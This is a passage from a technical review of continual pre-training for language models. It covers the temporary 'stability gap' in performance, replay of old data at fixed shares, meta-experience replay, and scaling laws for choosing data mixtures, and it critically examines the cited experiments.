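The same curve appeared in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model already trained on 3 trillion tokens. It also appeared in Pythia-410M when Guo and colleagues continued training it on newer general web text and tested it on common-sense questions. The pattern is therefore not limited to one model or to medicine.

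Two details make the medical result harder to interpret. Perplexity fell steadily in part because the researchers chose training text that resembled the articles on which they measured it. The fall shows that the model was learning medical prose, but not necessarily medicine. On two of the four tests, MedMCQA and MedQA, the model scored 25.4% before this training, barely better than guessing among four options. Those scores could hardly fall, so most of the drop probably came from the other two tests.

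The timing also suggests that re-warming the learning rate may account for some of the drop that Guo and colleagues attribute to the change of text. According to the appendix, the learning rate rose over the first 10% of each run, or 5 billion of 50 billion tokens. The scores reached their low point just as the rate reached its peak.

### The two-gradient explanation

Guo and colleagues adopt an explanation from the research on image classifiers, which splits each update into two parts:

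G = α · G_plasticity + (1 − α) · G_stability

The plasticity gradient lowers the loss on new material, and the stability gradient preserves performance on old material. The plasticity gradient dominates at first, because the stability gradient starts close to zero and grows only as performance on old material declines. The plasticity gradient then shrinks as the model learns the new material, until the two gradients balance and performance on old material recovers.

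The medical runs included no deliberate replay, so the stability gradient had to come from the new text. Guo and colleagues argue that medical web pages contain plenty of ordinary language and general knowledge, which act as a weak form of replay. They argue that the medical scores fell because the model temporarily lost general abilities that the tests also require, such as following instructions, even as its medical knowledge grew.

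Their better evidence is that scores on ten common-sense tests followed the same V-shaped curve during medical training, as expected if the model had temporarily lost general ability. They also found that, early on, the weights changed more than 1.35 times as much in the bottom five layers as in the top five, relative to their original values. They take this to mean that the top layers, which they associate with task knowledge, lacked a stability gradient. But a smaller change could just as well mean that the top layers suffered less damage, and the measurement doesn't separate the two gradients. Freezing the top five layers to protect them raised the final medical average by only 0.2 points over ordinary training.

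Experiments on image classifiers suggest that replaying more old data can't completely remove the gap. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained a network on five tasks in turn and kept all the data from earlier tasks in the training set at every switch. Accuracy on the first task still dropped severely whenever training on a new task began. The two-gradient explanation is consistent with this, because even complete replay contributes almost no gradient while the old loss is at its minimum. The right training objective is therefore not enough to prevent the drop, since the weights can pass through a region where the network does badly on old tasks before they reach a good solution.

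Hess and colleagues argue that a better path usually exists. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this with an experiment on agents that learn by trial and error. Two of the four training algorithms produced deep temporary drops on the first task, yet performance stayed high along straight lines between the weights before and after each stage. Finding such a path during training is harder. Hess and colleagues adjusted each update so that it would not conflict with the old tasks' gradient, but saw no clear and consistent benefit.

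The gap appears even when the new data come from the same distribution as the old. *Chunking* (2023) divided image datasets into random parts and found sudden drops in performance at the start of nearly every part. Language models seem less prone to this, since loss rose only momentarily between similar datasets under the infinite schedules of Ibrahim and colleagues.

In image classifiers, much of the early drop comes from the last layer. Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, replaced that layer with a rule that assigns each image to the class with the most similar average features. On one benchmark, the largest relative drop in accuracy on earlier tasks shrank from 54% to 14%, with no change to the rest of the network. The equivalent layer in a language model consists of the output vectors, which Han and colleagues saw drift when models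 trained on Korean. Nobody has shown that these vectors cause the stability gap in language models, and Chen and colleagues describe the gap in continual pre-training as theoretically underexplored.

### Three changes to the data

Guo and colleagues propose three ways to shorten the drop. One is to make several passes over a subset of the new text instead of one pass over all of it. After the first pass the text is no longer new, so the plasticity gradient should shrink sooner. With 5 billion randomly chosen medical tokens, OpenLlama-3B recovered faster, and its performance peaked on the fourth pass. With 1 billion tokens the model started well but soon overfitted, and with 10 billion the drop returned.

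Another remedy is to choose the subset by quality, defined as low perplexity under the word-sequence model fitted to medical Wikipedia. Lower perplexity means a page more closely resembles those articles, and the 2025 version of the paper calls this domain relevance instead. Performance recovered faster and more strongly with the selected 5 billion tokens than with random ones. No comparable filter worked for the general web text used with Pythia.

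The remaining change is to keep the data mixture close to the original training mixture. Guo and colleagues took the published proportions for Llama and replaced the web text, 82% of the total, with medical text. The other 18% remained general material such as code, books and encyclopedia articles, so this amounts to proxy replay. Drawing a fresh sample for each pass worked better than repeating the same one.

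The combined recipe used 20 billion tokens, 40% of the original budget:

| OpenLlama-3B | Tokens | MMLU medical | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 25.6 | 68.4 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 36.2 |
| One pass over all medical text | 50 billion | 26.1 | 70.4 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 37.4 |
| The same, re-warmed and re-decayed | 50 billion | 26.5 | 70.3 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 37.7 |
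| All three changes | 20 billion | 30.0 | 71.2 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.7 |

The average rose by 4.5 points, compared with 1.2 for the single pass, and scores on general common-sense tests also improved. In a similar experiment with legal text, the average rose from 35.5% to 39.7%, compared with 37.4% for a single pass.

The new recipe's advantage may not come entirely from the data. The appendix gives a learning rate of 0.0003 for the single-pass runs. For the runs with the new recipe, Guo and colleagues chose 0.00003 for this model, after finding that the higher rate damaged its general abilities. If the single pass did use the higher rate, some of the advantage comes from the new recipe's lower learning rate.

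The comparison with ordinary replay is also unreliable, because both versions of the paper print the same four test scores but label them differently. In the 2024 version, the scores are for a run that combined 10% replay with the first two remedies on 20 billion tokens, while in the 2025 version they are for plain replay of 10 billion tokens within a 50-billion-token budget.

### The Llama-3-8B medical model

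Guo and colleagues then applied the recipe to Llama-3-8B, with four passes over 5 billion tokens. This time the average medical score fell slightly and had not recovered by the end of continual pre-training, although perplexity on medical text was much lower. They suggest that the recipe worked less well because Meta had not published the model's original data mixture, so they had no reliable target for their own mixture.

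The improvement appeared only after they fine-tuned the model on each test's own training questions (for MMLU, which has none, they used those of MedMCQA):

| Llama-3-8B before fine-tuning | MMLU medical | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No continual pre-training | 82.3 | 75.8 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 69.8 |
| One pass over 50 billion tokens | 82.0 | 78.6 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 70.8 |
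| All three changes | 85.0 | 79.1 | 81.4 | 61.5 | 76.7 |

More than 80% of the gain over the single pass comes from MedMCQA. On the other three tests, the average difference is 1.4 points. MedQA also uses medical exam questions, but its score barely moved, so the jump on MedMCQA may reflect something specific to that test more than broader medical knowledge.

Guo and colleagues report no tests of Llama-3-8B's general ability after its medical training, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model kept its other skills or lost many of them. The common-sense results for OpenLlama-3B don't answer this question, because that model is smaller and had less pre-training, so it had less general ability to lose.

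### What a short trial can miss

A developer who tests a recipe on a few billion tokens may be measuring the bottom of a temporary drop. Suppose the full run lasts 50 billion tokens, and the learning rate warms up over the first 5 billion. A trial that stops after 2 billion ends with the learning rate at 40% of its peak and still rising. The model's old abilities will look worse than they would after the rate had come down, so a good recipe may seem to have failed.

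The opposite mistake is to assume that every early drop will reverse. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss curves of models with 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters:

L = L₀ + A · (S_pre + S_new)^(−α) − C₁ · D_pre − C₂ · D_new + B · (1 − (1 + E · S_new)^(−β))

S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and D measures how much the rate has fallen. The subscripts stand for pre-training and continual pre-training, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. For the loss on old text, the final term represents the damage from the distribution shift, which starts at zero and only grows. The loss can therefore recover only through the other terms, either because further learning also helps with the old text or because the learning rate falls. During re-warming, D_new becomes negative, which raises the loss.

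After long pre-training, S_pre is so large that more steps hardly change the second term, and little recovery is possible except by lowering the learning rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that the old loss can't return to its starting value if it started below the level that training on the new text alone would eventually reach. Ibrahim and colleagues' models fit this description. Their base model started with a loss of 2.17 on the Pile and ended at 2.44 after continued training without replay, while a model trained only on SlimPajama had a loss of 2.51. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on trillions of tokens is probably in the same position for most new datasets, although the formula hasn't been tested at that size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) describes an extreme form of the stability gap in models learning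 a new language, in which lost performance sometimes never returns.

To separate the two kinds of loss in a trial, a developer can save a copy of the model at several points after the warm-up and quickly lower the learning rate on each copy before testing it. Damage from the high rate should mostly disappear. If the remaining loss grows from one copy to the next, waiting longer is unlikely to help. Short trials are safer for comparing recipes than for predicting final scores. Ibrahim and colleagues found that differences between replay shares show up very early in training, so short runs can be ranked if they use the same schedule and stop at the same point.

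## Replay at a fixed share

When the new text resembles the old, a fixed replay share of 1% to 5% prevents most of the forgetting. A new language needs a larger share. Replay slightly weakens adaptation to the new text when the share is small, and weakens it more as the share grows.

### The algorithm

The training program needs a replay share r and a buffer, which is a store of old text cut into sequences. Abbes and colleagues describe a procedure that repeats four steps for each batch of N sequences:

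1. Take the next (1 − r)N sequences of new text.
2. Draw rN sequences at random from the buffer.
3. Combine them into one batch and make an ordinary update to the weights.
4. Add the new sequences to the buffer, so that later training stages can replay them too.

Ibrahim and colleagues used batches of 1,104 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a 5% share meant about 55 old sequences per batch. Over 300 billion tokens, this came to 15 billion tokens of old text, a twentieth of what the base model had trained on. They replayed the text in its original order because shuffling it had made no noticeable difference in early tests.

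If the buffer is too small to hold all the old text, reservoir sampling keeps its contents representative. Once the buffer is full with C sequences, the nth sequence to arrive enters with probability C/n and replaces one chosen at random. Every sequence seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer.

Language model developers rarely need this, because disk space is cheap. A token takes two bytes if the vocabulary has at most 65,536 entries, so 300 billion tokens fit in 600 gigabytes. Abbes and colleagues kept their buffer on disk, and a background process loaded old sequences into memory ahead of time. Retaining old data can be harder than finding space for it. *TiC-LM* points out that some of it may expire, and the developer then has to delete it.

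When the token budget is fixed, replay displaces new text. To use all the new text, a developer has to train 1/(1 − r) times as long, where r is the replay share. That is 1.05 times as long at a 5% share, 1.33 times at 25% and twice as long at 50%. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the budget fixed, while Abbes and colleagues let it grow, so a higher replay share means less new text in the first study and longer training in the second.

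Developers usually train on replayed text with the same next-token loss as on new text. Marek and colleagues used a penalty on changed predictions, which reduced forgetting slightly more but requires the base model's predictions as well as the text.

Thede and colleagues object that a developer has to set a fixed share before knowing what the model will forget. *When to Review* adds that uniform sampling can replay examples the model still remembers well and miss those it is forgetting.

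### Why a small share helps so much

A replay share r gives the old loss a weight of r and the new loss a weight of 1 − r. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, point out that replay therefore amounts to adding the old loss as a penalty. An invented model with only two parameters, a and b, shows what the penalty does. Suppose that

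L_old = ½(10a² + 0.1b²)

L_new = ½((a − 1)² + (b − 1)²)

The base model sits at a = b = 0, where the old loss is zero. The old loss is 100 times as sensitive to a as to b, while the new loss is equally sensitive to both. Setting the slope of the weighted loss to zero gives

a = (1 − r) / (1 + 9r)

b = (1 − r) / (1 − 0.9r)

| Replay share | a | b | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.05 | 0 |
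| 1% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 4.17 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

A replay share of 10% removes 77% of the damage. It moves *a* more than halfway back to its old value, because the old loss depends strongly on *a*, and leaves *b* close to the best value for the new text. Increasing the share to 30% lowers the old loss by another 0.95 but raises the new loss by 0.19.

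The first bit of replay is so cheap because the new loss is flat around its minimum. A small move away from the minimum hardly raises the new loss, while the old loss is still steep there. At the minimum of the weighted loss, the two slopes balance, so lowering the old loss by one more small unit raises the new loss by

r / (1 − r)

units. This exchange rate is 0.01 at a 1% share, 0.11 at 10%, 0.43 at 30% and 1 at 50%. It holds for any two smooth losses, provided that training reaches the minimum of their weighted sum.

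The example leaves out several things that matter in real training:

- **Range of curvature.** If the old loss has curvature h in some direction and the new loss has curvature 1, the weight in that direction ends at 1/(1 + h · r/(1 − r)). A 1% share therefore pulls it halfway back when h is 99. Large networks may have directions at least this sensitive, in which case 1% can do far more than it does here.
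- **Capacity.** Here each parameter has to settle on a compromise. A large model may have settings that suit both texts, so that replay costs almost nothing in the end. A full model has no such settings, as in Marek and colleagues' experiments with English and Spanish.
- **Limited training.** The example assumes that training reaches the minimum. A real run stops when its budget runs out, and replay leaves less of that budget for new text.
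- **The path.** The table shows only end points, so it can't show the temporary drop early in training.
- **Coverage.** The example uses the exact old loss. Real replay is a sample, and it may contain little or nothing about a rare subject.

In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) also conclude that replay changes the weights that training converges to, while methods that restrain changes to the weights affect only the speed of convergence. Their theoretical analysis of how models learn facts uses a simplified Transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer. In the two-parameter example, lowering the learning rate for a also affects only the speed, since a still ends at 1. But an explicit penalty on the distance from the old weights would move the end point in that example, so their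 conclusion doesn't hold for every model and every penalty.

### The comparison with retraining

Much later work on replay builds on a large experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. They took a 405-million-parameter model trained on the Pile and continued training it on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama or 200 billion tokens of German. Both totals include the replayed tokens.

The table shows the results for German. The base model's loss on the Pile was 2.17. The fourth column shows the rise in German loss from the row above, divided by the fall in Pile loss. The last column shows the range that the exchange rate r/(1 − r) predicts for that step.

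| Replay share | Pile loss | German loss | German loss paid per unit of Pile loss saved | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 | – | – |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 | 0.01 | 0–0.01 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 | 0.00 | 0.01–0.05 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 | 0.09 | 0.05–0.11 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.11–0.33 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.33–1.00 |

Replaying two billion tokens of English, 1% of the budget, removed more than half of the forgetting. A 25% share removed 88%. The increase in loss on new text closely follows the simple rule, allowing for losses rounded to two decimals, even though replay also replaced some of the new text in these runs. By this rule, going beyond 25% makes sense only if a developer would accept at least a third of a unit more loss on new text to save one unit of loss on old text.

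Training on SlimPajama needed much less replay. Forgetting fell from 0.27 without replay to 0.09 at a 1% share and 0.06 at 5%, while the loss on SlimPajama rose only from 2.50 to 2.51. At 50%, the model was slightly better on the Pile than the base model, but its SlimPajama loss rose to 2.54.

Ibrahim and colleagues then compared continually pre-trained models with models trained from scratch on all the old and new text. They chose 5% replay for SlimPajama and 25% for German, because higher shares improved the average loss only slightly and meant training on less new text.

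| Setting | Training | Old text | New text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million parameters, SlimPajama | Continued, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | From scratch | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 405 million parameters, German | Continued, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | From scratch | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 10 billion parameters, SlimPajama | Continued, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
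| | From scratch | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

The averages are nearly equal, even though retraining used 2 to 2.5 times as many tokens as the update. But in all three settings, the model updated with replay did better than the retrained model on new text and worse on old text.

Test scores follow a similar pattern. The small base model averaged 34.0% on English tests. After German training it scored 29.2% without replay and 32.5% with 25% replay, about the same as the retrained model's 32.4%. The 10-billion-parameter models averaged 47.7% when continued with 5% replay and 48.0% when retrained. But on MMLU, a test of knowledge across academic subjects, the continued model scored 28.8% and the retrained one 37.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so only the retrained model had clearly learned to do the test. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that limited training data caused this gap. They cite a later project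 in which a model's MMLU score improved during 50 billion tokens of further training with 60% replay.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested their 10-billion-parameter model only on the weak shift from one English collection to another, so the result for the strong shift to German comes from a 405-million-parameter model. They ran each setting only once and did not remove duplicates between the German training and test text. The larger model had trained on about 31 tokens per parameter, so it probably had more spare capacity than a current eight-billion-parameter model trained on trillions of tokens.

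### Many updates in a row

A developer who updates a model every month has to divide replay among a growing number of old datasets. *TiC-LM* tested this with three-billion-parameter models, which first trained on 110 billion tokens from the first monthly web crawl and then had an equal token budget for each of the next 113 crawls.

One rule gave every month seen so far an equal part of the budget. By the 114th month, this left less than 1% for new text, and the models adapted poorly. Another rule always gave half the budget to the current month and divided the rest equally among the earlier ones, so each of the 113 earlier months received about 0.4% by the end.

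In *TiC-LM*, combining replay with a lower peak learning rate at each update nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years. The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, while the continued model used 440 billion. The paper also tested different optimisers and two methods that penalise changes to important weights or to the model's outputs. Without replay, all of these levelled off at a higher loss on the web crawls than replay did. But replaying old crawls harmed performance on fast-changing subjects such as the programming library PyTorch.

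### More replay or a larger model

Replay added to the new text takes extra compute that a developer could instead use to train a larger model. Abbes and colleagues compared the two options in a paper published in conference proceedings in August 2026. They trained Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German in turn. The table shows the average loss on the three languages after all the training. The last column shows results with the addition of meta-experience replay, which is explained below.

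| Parameters | No replay | 25% replay | 50% replay | 25% with meta-experience replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 3.23 | 2.86 | 2.65 | 2.80 |
| 560 million | 2.90 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.18 |
| 5.7 billion | 1.47 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

A 50% replay share doubles the training compute for each new token, as does doubling the number of parameters. The 560-million-parameter model with 50% replay reached a loss of 2.29, while the 1.1-billion-parameter model without replay reached 2.50 with about the same training compute. The smaller model also takes less compute to run afterwards, since replay adds compute only during training.

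Raising the replay share from 25% to 50% takes 1.5 times the compute and lowered the loss of the 1.1-billion-parameter model by 0.21. Interpolating between the two largest models suggests that making the model 1.5 times larger would have lowered it by about 0.30. By the same estimate, more replay lowers the loss further than a larger model does at 560 million parameters, so a larger model is the better option only at the upper end of the range of model sizes.

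The results for the largest model are harder to interpret. Right after the English stage, its English loss was 1.90 without replay and 1.20 with 25% replay. The model with replay had seen some English text again during this stage, but a third more compute would hardly explain so large a gap. The English loss then rose by 0.10 in both runs during the French and German stages, so most of the advantage in the table existed before training on other languages could cause any forgetting. At 1.1 billion parameters, by contrast, the English loss rose by 0.70 without replay and only 0.28 with it. The study is good evidence that replay prevents forgetting in its three smaller models, but much weaker evidence for the largest.

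### Gradient alignment

Two gradients are aligned when their dot product is positive. Some methods enforce this by removing the part of each update that would raise the old loss. Abbes and colleagues instead used meta-experience replay, which is meant to guide the model towards weights where the gradients of different batches agree. It adds an occasional correction to ordinary replay:

1. Save a copy of the current weights.
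2. Train as usual on 500 batches, each a mix of new and replayed text.
3. Move every weight nine tenths of the way back to its saved value.
4. Save the result and continue with the next 500 batches.

The correction in the third step comes from an earlier method called Reptile. If θ_start and θ_end are the weights before and after the 500 batches, it sets

θ ← θ_start + ε(θ_end − θ_start), with ε = 0.1

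A weight that moved from 2.00 to 2.30 thus ends up at 2.03.

It is not obvious why this would align gradients. Take two batches whose gradients at the starting weights are g₁ and g₂. A plain gradient step on the first batch changes the weights, so the second gradient is no longer exactly g₂. Averaged over both possible orders, two steps with learning rate β move the weights by approximately

−β(g₁ + g₂) + ½β² ∇(g₁ · g₂)

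The first term lowers the loss on both batches. The second moves the weights to increase the dot product of the two batches' gradients, so that learning from one batch helps more with the other.

Ordinary training also contains this second term, but the correction gives it more weight. The correction reduces the whole move to a tenth, which shrinks both terms equally. An ordinary run could make the same net progress with a tenth of the learning rate, but its second term would then be a hundred times smaller, because that term scales with β². Relative to progress on the loss, alignment is therefore ten times as strong with the correction. This calculation assumes small, plain gradient steps, whereas Abbes and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and corrected the weights only after 500 batches.

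The correction takes almost no compute, and it lowered the average loss at every model size. In the largest model, 25% replay with the correction did better than 50% replay without it. The average loss measured immediately after training on each language was also lower at every size, so the correction improved retention without making the models worse at learning new languages. Abbes and colleagues also extended the sequence to five languages by adding Arabic and Japanese, and found that 50% replay with the correction still prevented forgetting in a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

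These results don't establish that gradient alignment is the reason. Moving the weights back also keeps them closer to the old model, which limits forgetting whether or not the gradients align. Abbes and colleagues didn't report the gradients' dot products or compare the method with an ordinary run at a lower learning rate.

### When replay improves the new task

So far, replay has seemed worth using to preserve old abilities, even though it leaves less room for new text. Kotha and Liang, in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (March 2026), found that it can also help a model learn the new material when that material is scarce.

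The experiments used 150-million-parameter models trained on 4 billion tokens. The data included only 4 million distinct tokens of a target type (mathematics, program code or examples of following instructions), and the rest was general web text. The standard recipe trained on all the web text first and then on the target text, repeated many times. Its learning rate and number of repetitions were tuned so that replay would be compared with a strong baseline. The replay recipe moved some of the web text from the first stage into the second, keeping the total number of steps the same.

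They express the benefit as data efficiency. A factor of 1.5 means that the recipe without replay would need 1.5 times as much target text to reach the same loss. To estimate the factor, they trained models on different amounts of target text and fitted a curve of loss against the amount of text.

| Target text | Separate fine-tuning stage | One continuous learning-rate schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.06 |
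| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 |

(A figure caption in the paper attributes the factors 1.87 and 2.06 to mathematics, but the main text gives them for instructions.)

Each column compares replay with its own baseline. In the second column, the learning rate stayed high until the last 10% of training instead of falling and rising again. This change alone made the target text 2.8 to 9.9 times as useful, a much larger gain than replay added. Most developers who start from a finished open model can use replay but not this schedule.

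Kotha and Liang also tested replay on models with eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on recordings of people using websites, and mixed in general instruction data in place of the data from the previous training stage. Replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points, from 32.9%. They then continued training the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 200 million tokens of Basque, replaying SlimPajama in place of the original pre-training data. Replay raised accuracy on a Basque test of common-sense reasoning by up to 2 points. This gain is small and comes from a single test, but it appeared over a range of replay shares and also with only 40 million tokens of Basque. Both experiments added replay on top of the new data, so the models with replay trained for longer.

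They suggest two reasons for the benefit. Replay may soften the unstable start of fine-tuning, and it may reduce overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of a small dataset. They illustrate overfitting with a linear model that has 400 parameters. With fewer than 400 new examples, the model can fit their random noise perfectly, which makes its predictions worse. Old examples constrain the parameters, so the model has less freedom to fit noise. In this example, a direct penalty on large parameters worked better than replay. But weight decay, the closest equivalent in real language models, hardly helped, so the analogy explains only part of the result.

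Bethune and colleagues found a similar pattern in models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on 0.3 to 30 million tokens from 12 fields. A 1% replay share prevented most forgetting. On a small set of company emails, some replay also lowered the loss on held-out emails, but too much raised it again because the model saw too few emails.

The benefit shrinks when the model has already trained on the target material. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the target code into the first stage, replay in the second stage no longer helped and sometimes hurt. The benefit also shrinks with more new text. In the Basque experiment, the improvement in loss was smaller with more tokens, although the gain in accuracy remained. Ibrahim and colleagues used at least 200 billion tokens of new text and found that no share of replay improved the loss on it. Overfitting is a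 minor concern when a model trains on each text only once, so replay probably won't lower the loss on new text when there are billions of tokens of it.

It may still improve what the model can do with the new material. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* continued training several models on 4.7 billion tokens of Basque, with or without a 20% share of English. English made little difference to Basque perplexity but raised accuracy on Basque tests:

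| Base model | Basque only | With 20% English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.9% | 34.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.2% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.0% | 49.4% |

The tests give the model a few solved examples before each question, so it has to work out the pattern as well as understand Basque. To measure the first skill separately, the study also used puzzles that came with solved examples but involved no language, such as picking the largest of three numbers. Llama 2 7B solved 45% of these before training, 20% after training on Basque alone and 43% after training on Basque with English. Replaying English preserved the model's ability to learn from examples, which it needed to show what it had learned of Basque. Replay had a much smaller effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which was already better at Basque. Its puzzle score stayed near 41% even without English, and replay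 raised its Basque accuracy by only 0.9 points.

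## Predicting the right mixture from small runs

Testing several replay shares on a full-sized model takes a full training run for each share. Researchers have therefore fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to many small runs to predict how a larger model will perform at any share. The formulas closely match the runs they were fitted to. But the replay shares derived from them range from about 1% to 70%, and few of the runs used models as large as eight billion parameters.

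### The adaptation–forgetting curve

When every run uses the same number of tokens, more replay means less new text. To measure this tradeoff, a developer can train the same model at several replay shares and plot each run's loss on new text against its loss on old text. The developer can discard any run that does worse than another on both. The remaining runs form a curve along which a lower loss on one kind of text comes with a higher loss on the other.

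The best point on this curve depends on how much the developer values the old abilities, so measurement alone can't determine it. Suppose the developer wants to minimise L(new) + w · L(old), where L is the loss on each kind of text and w is the weight given to the old text. Among the six replay shares that Ibrahim and colleagues tested on German, 50% is best if w is 1, and 25% is best if w is 0.5. If w is 0.1, 10% is best, but only slightly better than 5%. Developers can also set a limit, such as a rise of at most 3% in the loss on old text, and choose the smallest share that meets it.

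### The D-CPT law

Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, extended the Chinchilla law, a 2022 formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its number of training tokens. They added the mixture:

L = E + A/N^α + B · r^η / D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in continual pre-training, old and new together. r is the share of the mixture that comes from the text whose loss is being predicted, so it is the replay share for old text and one minus the replay share for new text. The other nine symbols are constants, fitted separately for the two losses. E is the part of the loss that remains however the other terms change, and ε, typically about 0.1, keeps the last term finite when r is zero.

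The runs used Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters. Que and colleagues mixed general text with code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music or medical text in nine proportions, and trained on up to 26 billion tokens. They measured accuracy by R², the fraction of the variation in loss that the formula accounts for:

| Data left out of the fit | R², old text | R², new text |
|---|---|---|
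| None | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| Two of the nine mixtures | 0.996 | 0.972 |
| One of the three model sizes | 0.971 | 0.952 |
| A third of the range of training lengths | 0.986 | 0.913 |

The formula is therefore better at predicting results for an untested mixture than at predicting the new-text loss of another model size or a longer run. It also predicted the general-text loss of one larger model, with seven billion parameters, well, but that test covered only code, at a 20% replay share.

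In one application, they estimated that a 1.8-billion-parameter model needed at least 7.6% general text in its mixture during 10 billion tokens of training on chemistry to keep its loss on general text from rising by more than 3%. The predicted loss on general text was 2.946, and the measured loss was 2.945. The limit was fairly loose, since a 3% rise from the starting loss of 2.86 raises perplexity by about 9%.

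In another, they had 5 billion tokens of music data and wanted to add whatever amount of general text would give the lowest loss on music. The formula gave a replay share of 26.8%, and the run at that share had the lowest loss of the ten they tried. But the losses were uneven, at 0.739, 0.731 and 0.734 for replay shares of 29%, 26.8% and 25%, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

The formula has a serious flaw at small replay shares. It always predicts that the loss on old text falls as training gets longer, except at a share of zero, where the term containing D vanishes and the predicted loss is the same after one billion tokens as after 100 billion. The actual loss on general text rose with training when its share was 5% or less. Que and colleagues found that the loss switched from rising to falling at a share somewhere between 0% and 10% in all six fields. They consider predictions below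 the switching point meaningless, partly because developers may not care about such small shares. Yet this range includes the 1% to 5% that prevented most of the forgetting in other experiments, and perhaps their own 7.6%.

The fit also takes a lot of computation, with the main experiments using about 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. To reduce this, Que and colleagues added a term F/K^μ, where K describes how easily a model learns a field. They estimated K from the loss early in a short run, using about 1% of the usual training computation. For fields left out of the fit, R² was 0.99 on general text but only 0.86 on text from the field itself.

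### The critical mixture ratio

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, looked for the largest share of new text that a model can take without lasting harm. They pre-trained models of 460 million to 3.1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. Then they trained each one on 20 billion tokens that mixed financial text with fresh text of the old kind. For each mixture, they fitted the change in loss since the start:

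ΔL(new) = α₁ · T^s₁ + β₁

ΔL(old) = α₂ · T^s₂ + α₃ · T^s₃ + β₂

T is the amount of training, in units of 200 million tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The formula for the loss on old text needs two powers of T because this loss rises at first and may later fall.

A mixture counts as feasible if it meets two conditions. The loss on old text must end no more than 0.05 above the base model's. At some point during the run, the slope of ΔL(new) + λ · ΔL(old) must also reach zero or below. Gu and colleagues set λ between 100 and 7,000, which gives old text so much weight that the second condition nearly amounts to requiring its loss to have peaked. The critical mixture ratio is the largest feasible share of new text, and it follows

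R = α₄ · T^s₄ + β₃

For the 3.1-billion-parameter model, the fitted formula is R = 0.844 − 2.537 · T^(−0.421). At T = 100, or 20 billion tokens, it gives 47.8% new text and 52.2% replay. Replay shares for the smaller models were 58.6% at 1.6 billion parameters, 65.1% at 940 million and 70.2% at 460 million.

These shares are high mostly because of the second condition. The published coefficients for the 460-million-parameter model show how little forgetting was at stake:

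| Replay share | Rise in old loss after 20 billion tokens | Training before the old loss starts to fall |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.008 | 16 billion tokens |
| 67% | 0.011 | 23 billion tokens |
| 50% | 0.017 | 47 billion tokens |
| 25% | 0.032 | 99 billion tokens |
| 0% | 0.149 | Never |

A 25% replay share kept the rise in loss on the old data well below 0.05. A 67% share failed only because that loss would have peaked about 3 billion tokens after the run ended. A developer who cares about how much the model forgets, and not whether the forgetting has started to reverse, would need much less replay than the critical ratio implies.

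Gu and colleagues predicted the loss on financial text at an untested mixture to within 0.05%, but they report no run at any of the predicted critical ratios, so those remain untested. Extending the formula to longer training also gives implausible results. For the smallest model, the critical share of new text passes 100% at about 217 billion tokens, which would mean that a long enough run needs no replay. Yet when Ibrahim and colleagues trained a similar-sized model on 200 billion tokens of German without replay, its loss on the old data ended 1.39 above the starting value. The formula also cannot give a share for an eight-billion-parameter model, because each fit applies to only one model size.

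### The forgetting law and the 1% result

Bethune and colleagues predicted forgetting directly, in a setting where new text is scarce:

L_old = L_old,base + A · D^β / ((1 + B · p) · N)^α + E

Here D is the number of distinct tokens of new text, p is the replay share, and the constants A, B, E, α and β are specific to each field and unrelated to those in the D-CPT law. Forgetting increases with the amount of new text and decreases with model size. Replay has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by 1 + Bp.

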